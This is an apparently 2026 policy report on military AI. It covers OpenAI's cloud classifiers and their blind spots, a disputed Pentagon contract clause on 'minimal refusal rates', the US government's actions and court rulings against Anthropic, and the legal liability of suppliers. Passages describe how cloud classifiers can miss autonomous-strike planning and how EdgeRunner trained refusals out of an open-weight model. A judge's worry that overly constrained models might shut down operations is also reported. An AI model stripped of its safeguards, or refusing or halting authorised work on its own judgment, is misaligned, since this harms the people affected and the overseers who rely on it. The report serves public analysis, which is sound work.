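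The company has less control over a classified cloud than over its own data centre, because its staff need the government's permission to access the machines. NSPM-11, issued three months after OpenAI's agreement, prohibits unapproved changes to military AI systems, and this rule might also cover classifier updates. If so, OpenAI could have "full discretion" over its safety stack on paper but still need approval to improve it.

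### Could OpenAI enforce its red lines?

OpenAI says its design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says other AI companies have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism has some support in Anthropic's case, since a federal court found that the company's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under the agreement, because such weapons would require edge deployment.

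A model in the cloud can plan an attack, for example on a convoy, and leave drones to carry it out without anyone's approval. OpenAI's classifiers could read the commander's order and the plan, but both could be worded the same way for drones whose pilots approve every attack. Whether a pilot must approve depends on the drones' settings, which the classifiers can't access. OpenAI could block all planning for armed drones, but that would also block uses that its contract allows.

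A cleared engineer who knew how the drones worked might notice the problem, so cleared staff are probably the best safeguard in this case. The engineer would first have to know which weapons will receive the plan. OpenAI could help by requiring the Pentagon to list every system that uses its model's output, and by reviewing any weapon on the list before it is connected. OpenAI has not announced such a requirement.

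Parts of such a system already exist. OpenAI reportedly supported an entry in the drone-swarm contest, and Claude reportedly proposed targets for the war in Iran. The Intercept also cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips.

OpenAI's design should work better against mass surveillance. A model can't summarise millions of messages unless they pass through it, and a classifier could detect the volume or repeated searches for named people. But it might not be able to identify which of those people were American, or whether a court had approved the search.

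### The "minimal refusal rates" document

OpenAI wrote in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off". A contract document that The Intercept later obtained through its lawsuit raised doubts about this. The document, labelled P00003, expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement and required the company, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify which requests the models should accept or how low the rate should be.

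OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had removed it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date.

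Some evidence casts doubt on the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a document on 6 February indicating that the company agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003, but the signature doesn't establish that this version contained the disputed phrase. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all of its text. Publishing that section would probably settle the question.

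By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for the wording, so the document is good evidence of what the department wanted. The phrase's practical meaning is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant a model that stopped refusing legitimate questions but still ran behind classifiers. An agreed list of test questions, with a target for each kind of question, would have made clear which was meant.

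### When anyone can download the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the company's classifiers. Only the limits built into the model remain, and further training can weaken those.

EdgeRunner, for example, built a military model on an open-weight OpenAI model, and the military model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions. EdgeRunner then altered it to refuse far fewer, with a small average loss of accuracy on military tasks. Removing nearly all the refusals reduced accuracy much more, so FitzGerald and colleagues recommend building military models from the start without the safety training behind these refusals. They would still keep safeguards that do not interfere with a mission.

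OpenAI can therefore keep its strongest models in the cloud, with all their safeguards, while a military contractor alters one of its weaker open-weight models without permission. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest ones. A less capable model may be enough to translate messages or steer a drone, even if it could not find new flaws in well-protected software.

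## How governments override a company's limits

A government that dislikes a company's limits can buy from a competitor, end the company's contracts, bar it from future work, or use legal powers to make it comply. In February and March 2026 the US government used or threatened all of these against Anthropic. Two courts have since disagreed about much of what it did.

### Buying elsewhere, ending contracts and blacklisting

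A government's simplest option is to buy from another company, which needs no special legal power. This works best when several companies sell similar models, which is one reason the White House told agencies in NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, to stop depending on single suppliers. Switching still takes time. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude on its classified networks, and the NSA kept using Mythos despite the ban.

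American government contracts normally let an agency end them "for convenience", which means the company has done nothing wrong and the agency pays for the work done so far. If the company broke its promises, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and the company may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. "Other transaction" agreements follow their own negotiated terms.

Blacklisting goes further because it can also affect a company's dealings with other firms. The usual method, debarment, typically lasts up to three years and requires advance notice, a chance to respond, and grounds such as fraud. A supply-chain risk designation is faster. Under one of the two laws the Pentagon used, section 3252 of the US military code, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less drastic measure would work, and explain this to Congress. The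 secretary can then exclude the supplier from sensitive national security systems, including as a subcontractor. An integrator like Palantir would have to remove the supplier's model from those systems even if it was happy with the model.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to get parts and materials sooner, and in 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

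It is unclear whether the act could force an AI company to drop its limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it does not sell Claude for autonomous weapons on any terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model Anthropic already sells, and that only a contract clause prevents this use. This reply is fairly strong, because Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. It would be much weaker if the government wanted Anthropic to train a new model that refused less, because the government would then be ordering new work that the company objected to doing.

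A president cannot take what the military needs without a law that allows it. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### Companies in China

Chinese law gives companies less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property and services.

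Chinese companies do not always obey their government. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by China's central bank. The United States can also compel companies, and can secretly order communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. The main difference is that an American company can fight the defence ministry in public, before judges who may rule against the government, while a Chinese company has no realistic prospect of doing so.

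### The ultimatum of February 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk in the company before March 2026. The two sides exchanged contract drafts by email over the winter, but neither gave way on Anthropic's two remaining limits.

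When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

These two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude endangers the military and the other implies that the military needs it. A government that valued a product but distrusted its maker could believe both, though it would normally look for a safe way to keep the product before banning it.

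Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Soon afterwards, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed this ban.

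### Designations, removal orders and an injunction

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation afterwards, on Monday 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained about the company's statements to the press and about an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself.

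Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the following day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all military systems within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already begun to act on Trump's post, and the Treasury and the State Department were among those that dropped Claude.

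Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching to other suppliers. On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of AI during a war than to a "relatively contained" financial risk for one company.

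These decisions reversed only part of what the government had done. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and defence contractors could use it for work outside their defence contracts. MeriTalk reported that the label still in force barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on those contracts.

How much the measures cost Anthropic is unclear. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction meant that nobody could test this forecast. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen.

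### Two courts, two laws

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning in detail.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
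|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product and so deny its function |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
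| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional, because nothing was urgent | Lawful, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| Less drastic measures | No evidence that anyone had considered them | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Decision | Designation, wider federal ban and order to contractors unlawful | Designation lawful |

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Its officials had threatened to declare Claude essential, had continued negotiating after calling Anthropic "hostile", and were discussing Mythos with the company during the case. Their explanation had also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation. Anthropic then produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no access to a model after delivering it to a classified system. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from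 future versions.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that worry about future versions. Anthropic shapes how each new Claude behaves, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but under the 2018 act the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Defense News reported that Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

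The Pentagon already tested each version before using it, which might have reduced this risk, but its lawyers said at a hearing in July that it could not evaluate a model as it would a piece of hardware. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, quotes them calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". That description fits every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

### How both rulings can stand

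The two courts reviewed separate decisions made under different laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges to exclusions under the 2018 act, and that court's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower section 3252. A company can therefore count as a supply-chain risk under one law but not the other.

Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had motivated the government, while the D.C. Circuit found no link between the company's views on AI safety and its exclusion. Yet Hegseth made both designations in the same week, and the Pentagon relied on Michael's reasoning in both cases.

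Both motives were probably real. The refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance agency also had to stop, or why a company that sold boots to the army could no longer use Claude for its accounts. The unusual breadth of the February orders is some of the best evidence that they were meant as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure.

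The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects its business elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, read the 2018 act more narrowly. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and tried to enforce them through a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

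Her warning seems justified. Every AI company shapes its model's behaviour through training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any of them. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, which gives it at least as much influence over its models as Anthropic had over Claude. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that contractors face more uncertainty.

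On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he claimed urgency in a single sentence and then skipped the notice Congress required. It also argues that it received less protection than organisations the government suspects of terrorism, and that the majority ignored the Pentagon's attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" when finding no retaliation.

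The full court rarely rehears cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and neither side had announced a settlement. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

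### What NSPM-11 does to the power to withdraw

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed NSPM-11. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of" a system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The memorandum mentions approval only at the end of this list, so approval may apply only to modifications. If so, no supplier may keep the ability to stop a system, even with approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) is less strict, requiring approval before a company disables, degrades or modifies a system. Neither version would let a company cut off a US military customer as Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's defence ministry.

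"Prevent use" could also cover more than a shutdown. A classifier that blocks requests to rank targets prevents one use of the model, even though the model still works for other tasks. Agencies could reasonably treat an agreed safeguard as part of the system they bought, but they could also cite the memorandum to demand that the company remove the safeguard.

A company can still decline to sell, because the memorandum gives orders to agencies and does not require any company to sign a contract. Once a company has signed, it can leave only in the ways the contract allows. OpenAI, for example, says it could end its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Its models run in the cloud, so ending the agreement could stop them from working, which the memorandum directs agencies to prevent. Agencies might insist on a long transition period or on the right to keep running the last version.

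When a contract ends, a company can refuse to supply its next model. This may be the most useful power it has left, because an old model quickly becomes outdated. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's control over future versions as a security risk, so the government could blacklist a company that uses this power to bargain.

NSPM-11's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers contracts on which they are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent operations, testing and sharing information about threats, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions would let the government keep using a model it needs while punishing the company that supplies it.

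Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the policies to become contract requirements. The policies also forbid "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which in principle protects the public as well as the military. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The ban does not cover surveillance that is already legal, such as searching personal data bought from brokers.

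### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this argument by deciding which uses are lawful. If the law applied to the Pentagon whichever model it used, it would also keep companies from losing business to less scrupulous rivals.

The bill closest to Anthropic's concern about surveillance, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, predates the dispute. It would stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Another proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have required meaningful human control over any nuclear launch, but it did not pass as a separate law.

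The Senate and House committees' drafts on autonomous weapons are more likely to matter soon, because they are part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The two chambers must agree on one text before any provision can take effect. The reported provisions concern what the Pentagon may do and would not settle whether a supplier can set stricter limits.

Individual members of Congress have mostly asked questions. Warren demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Hearings could reveal which terms the companies have accepted, but they would not bind the Pentagon.

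### The case for government command

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that decisions about war belong to people voters can remove. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

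This objection reflects a practical danger. Michael told Lin's court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. They may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for someone at the company to answer the phone. Musk's reported Starlink cut-off in 2022 is the obvious precedent.

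The argument becomes stronger as fewer companies can build the best models. If all of them adopted the same limits, they would in effect be making national policy that no one voted for.

Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. It stated its limits before the Pentagon signed, so the military could plan around them. It also offered to help move the work to another supplier, and it could not switch Claude off. Other companies have also refused lawful government uses of their products. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. The states found other suppliers or methods without having to declare Pfizer a threat to national security, and some passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret.

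The government can answer that its relationship with a company changes once it depends on the company's model. When thousands of officers and several other programs rely on a model, replacing it takes months, and its maker can use that delay to bargain. This is a good reason to keep several suppliers ready and to require long notice before any of them leaves, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that has offered to leave in an orderly way.

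### The case for a company's right to refuse

Congress may never have considered a use that the law allows, so a company that refuses that use is not always defying voters' will. When legislators wrote the main American surveillance laws, no agency could use software to read and summarise millions of people's messages. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address.

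Governments also make mistakes about what is lawful, sometimes in secret. After 11 September 2001, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Government lawyers defended the programme for years, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law they relied on did not authorise it. USA Today reported in 2006 that the phone company Qwest had refused to take part because it doubted the collection was legal. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a company in Qwest's position would have had to accept the government's view of the law before disputing it.

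People who think the government should have the final say reply that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that company executives have no better mandate to fill the gaps. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a company that refused to help defend Taiwan because it wanted to keep its Chinese customers. Refusal may also achieve little, since the NSA got its records from other phone companies and the Pentagon signed with Anthropic's rivals.

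Even an unsuccessful refusal can inform voters and legislators, who can't correct a misuse they don't know about. Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the Pentagon's demands, and within days OpenAI had strengthened its terms on surveillance. Informing the public this way depends on companies being able to refuse without risking their other business, so the breadth of the government's response matters more than its decision to buy from another company.

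The most defensible division of authority lets the government decide how to fight and whose models to use, and lets companies decide what to sell, as long as they state their limits in advance and cannot interrupt an operation. This division is hardest to apply when only one company has a model the military badly needs. In that case, it would be more honest for the government to use the Defense Production Act than to label the company a supply-chain risk, because it would have to admit that it needed the product.

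## Legal responsibility of companies and their staff

A company that accepts "any lawful use" of its technology can still end up in court if its customer breaks the law. Selling a lawful product is not normally a crime, even if the buyer later uses it to commit one, but it may become a crime if the seller knows what the buyer is doing and keeps helping. Courts developed much of this law when they tried German businessmen after the Second World War.

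### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a pesticide that the German army and the SS used to kill lice. The SS also used it to murder people in Auschwitz and other camps. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, the firm that distributed the gas in eastern Germany and beyond. They were the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and its senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, prosecutors accused them of supplying the gas "well knowing" that it would kill prisoners.

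The product had a real civilian use, so the case depended largely on what the men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch advised military leaders on killing Jews with the gas and offered to train SS men. One former stenographer said she had read a report by Tesch stating that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Another said that Tesch had told her it was being used on people, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied the allegations, and his lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime. Weinbacher's lawyer added that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so the size of the orders would not have revealed the killing.

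No witness had direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. The prosecution relied on his position, since he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year while Tesch travelled and could read the accounts and travel reports. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, whom the British hanged, and acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had said that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty unless he was able to influence or prevent the deliveries.

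Tesch's lawyer also pleaded that the SS would have achieved its aims without him, but the court still convicted Tesch. An AI company can often make a similar argument, that its rivals would supply the technology if it didn't, and it may be right.

### The IG Farben trial

IG Farben, a giant German chemical company, owned 42.5% of Degesch, the company that supplied Zyklon B. A US tribunal in Nuremberg tried 23 of Farben's directors and managers in 1947 and 1948. Three of them sat on Degesch's supervisory board, which seldom met. In its judgment, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, the tribunal concluded that the three had no significant knowledge of how Degesch's customers used its products and no persuasive influence on its management.

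The tribunal convicted 13 of the 23 defendants on other charges, which concerned slave labour and plunder in occupied countries. It sentenced them to between one and a half and eight years in prison and acquitted the other ten, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case 6, The IG Farben Case*.

Both courts looked for knowledge of the crime and some power over the supply. In a small firm like Tesch's, one person could easily have both. In a large company like Farben, or a large AI company working on classified networks, the engineer who sees how a customer uses the product may have no say over the contract, and the executive who signs it may never learn about that use.

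### Knowledge or purpose?

The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally convicted people of aiding a crime if they knew about it and their help had a substantial effect on it, even if they did not want the crime to happen. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal seemed to add a requirement when it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Serbian general, because he had not "specifically directed" his army's aid towards the crimes of the Bosnian Serb forces who received it. Within a year, other appeal judges at the same tribunal rejected that requirement.

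The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), has stricter wording. Under Article 25(3)(c), an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. On a narrow reading, a supplier who knows about a massacre but cares only about being paid is not an accomplice. Others argue that it is enough that the supplier meant to provide the help and knew what it would be used for. Another paragraph of the same article covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends, so it may cover some suppliers whom the first does not. The ICC has never tried a business executive for selling a product to a war criminal, so the question remains open.

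In *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Hassan and Osman consider it highly likely that people who provide the means for crimes committed with autonomous weapons are responsible under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute. That seems too confident unless prosecutors can prove that these people acted for the purpose of facilitating the crimes, as well as knowing about them.

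National courts can apply their own tests. In 2021 France's highest criminal court ruled that a company could be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knew about them and helped make them easier to commit, even if its motives were only commercial. The case concerned the cement maker Lafarge, which had paid armed groups to keep its factory in Syria running. Dutch courts convicted a trader, Frans van Anraat, of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals to Iraq, which made them into poison gas in the 1980s. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not show that he knew of any genocidal plan.

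### Three AI cases

Suppose a company sells a defence ministry the same general model it sells to everyone, and a unit secretly uses it to plan a massacre. The company's staff have helped, but they are almost certainly not accomplices because they did not know. American civil law is similar. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use a service open to nearly anyone. Executives who deliberately avoid finding out how their model is used face more legal risk, because many national courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

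In a second case, the company customises a model to choose targets. Its staff know that the model will help to kill people, and they contribute much more substantially. But choosing military targets is lawful, so knowing about the targeting is different from knowing about a crime. The staff would face a real risk of liability if the customer's instructions revealed an unlawful aim, for example if officers asked them to remove a warning about schools so that the officers could attack schools. Knowing that the model makes mistakes is probably not enough to make staff criminally liable. At the ICC, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and if the attacker committed no crime, the supplier cannot have aided one. On the public evidence, the strike on the school in Minab looks more like a mistake than an intentional attack on children, though the Pentagon's findings remain secret.

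The third case is the most dangerous for a company: it continues its service after journalists or UN investigators publish credible evidence that a customer is deliberately attacking civilians. The company can no longer claim it had no warning, and each renewal or update is a new decision to help. Prosecutors would still need to connect the service to the crimes, which is hard if the customer uses several suppliers and keeps its records secret. A news report may also be wrong, so a company that promptly investigates is in a better position than one that ignores the report.

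Drosihn's acquittal would probably protect a junior engineer who knew about the crimes but could not stop the service. It would be a weaker defence for an executive who had signed a contract giving up the right to stop it. Some terms that governments now demand, such as those reported for Israel's Nimbus contract, could therefore increase an executive's legal risk.

### Which courts can hear a case?

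The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only people, so a convicted executive can go to prison while the company keeps its contracts and profits. *Of Code and Consequence* explains that delegates at the 1998 conference that wrote the Rome Statute considered letting the court try companies too. Some objected that many countries' laws did not recognise corporate crime, or that the idea did not suit such a court.

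The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction also depends on where a crime happened and the nationality of the accused. The United States, Israel, Russia and Iran are not members. Ukraine is a member, and the court treats Palestine as one, so it could in principle try an American executive for crimes in Ukraine or Gaza. It could not try an American executive for crimes in Minab, Iran, unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.

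Some countries, including France and the Netherlands, can prosecute companies as well as people, and many countries can try war crimes committed abroad. But governments rarely prosecute suppliers to their own armies, and Tesch and Farben's managers stood trial because Germany had lost the war.

In civil cases, victims sue for money. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) largely ended their hopes of doing so under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 American law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, had accused Cisco of designing a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to find and torture them. The majority ruled that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the 1789 law. It also ruled that victims cannot sue accomplices under a separate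 law on torture, because that law does not mention accomplices.

Cisco allegedly custom-built the system and promised to tailor it to the persecution of Falun Gong. No court has tested these allegations, but they go further than the second AI case above because they include knowledge of an unlawful aim. If even these allegations cannot support such a claim, foreign victims of a customised targeting model have little chance of bringing one. Congress could change this, and ordinary claims such as negligence are still possible.

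### Lawsuits over wartime technology

In December 2025, Ukrainians filed five negligence suits in a Texas state court against the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser, according to Kohanets's *Ukrainian citizens file five lawsuits against US chipmakers* (2025). They say the companies' chips ended up in Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones. B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured* quotes one suit's accusation of "willful ignorance" about middlemen who resold restricted chips to Russia. One of the attacks at issue is the Russian strike on Kyiv on 8 July 2024, which Kyiv Independent describes as among the deadliest on the city. By May 2026 the dispute was in a federal court in Dallas, where the companies were asking for dismissal, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US tech giants fight lawsuit claiming their chips power Russian strikes*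 (2026).

Seven other Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, in New York on 11 August 2026. They say Russian drone units used the company's long-range radio links to hunt civilians. Their claims include negligence, defective design and aiding assault, according to their law firm DiCello Levitt's summary, *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued for Allegedly Supplying Russia's Human Safari Drone*. *Ukrainians sue tech company over use of its equipment by Russian army* reports that they want more than $75 million and a way to remotely disable unauthorised devices in Russia and occupied Ukraine. When TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* appeared, Ubiquiti had not commented and no US or EU authority had charged it.

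To show negligence, these plaintiffs must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this led to their injuries, even though resellers and Russian soldiers made decisions in between. They do not have to prove that the company knew about a particular attack. An AI company that hosted the model itself and could see the account would find it harder to blame a reseller. The remote switch-off that the Ukrainians want also resembles the power that US agencies must deny their own suppliers under NSPM-11.

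Other countries' courts and regulators may be more open to such claims. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear a case, filed in late 2022, accusing Meta of promoting posts that incited killings during Ethiopia's civil war. The complaint to Ireland's data regulator about Microsoft and Unit 8200 relies on privacy law, so it doesn't require proof of a war crime.

### When engineers lose civilian protection

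Company employees are civilians, so an enemy may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy militarily or to harm protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must do it to support one side against another.

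An engineer who trains a general model in California does not meet the second condition, and neither does a worker who builds missiles in a factory, because soldiers still have to decide how to use the product. An engineer who adjusts a model during an attack so that it can find a particular convoy probably meets all three. Engineers who repair software at a headquarters or retrain a model every night on the day's strikes fall between these cases. Lawyers could disagree about them because the United States takes a broader view of direct participation than the Red Cross.

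AI may push more company staff into riskier work. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many military AI products will need constant monitoring and updates during use, and that some armies will depend on their suppliers' advice. OpenAI's engineers may already work at combatant commands. Even if they keep their civilian protection from direct attack, they could be killed in a lawful attack on the headquarters where they work. If an enemy captures a civilian who has fought, it can also prosecute that person for acts that would be lawful for a soldier. Employers should explain these risks to staff before sending them.

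### When a data centre becomes a target

A data centre is normally a civilian object. To treat it as a military objective, an attacker needs to show both that its use, purpose, nature or location makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf on the second day of the 2026 war. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) dates the attack to 1 March, but *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 March. Two damaged sites were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, while other accounts describe a direct attack. Banks and payment services lost access.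 SMEX reports further Iranian attacks on Amazon's Bahrain sites in March and April. It also reports US and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

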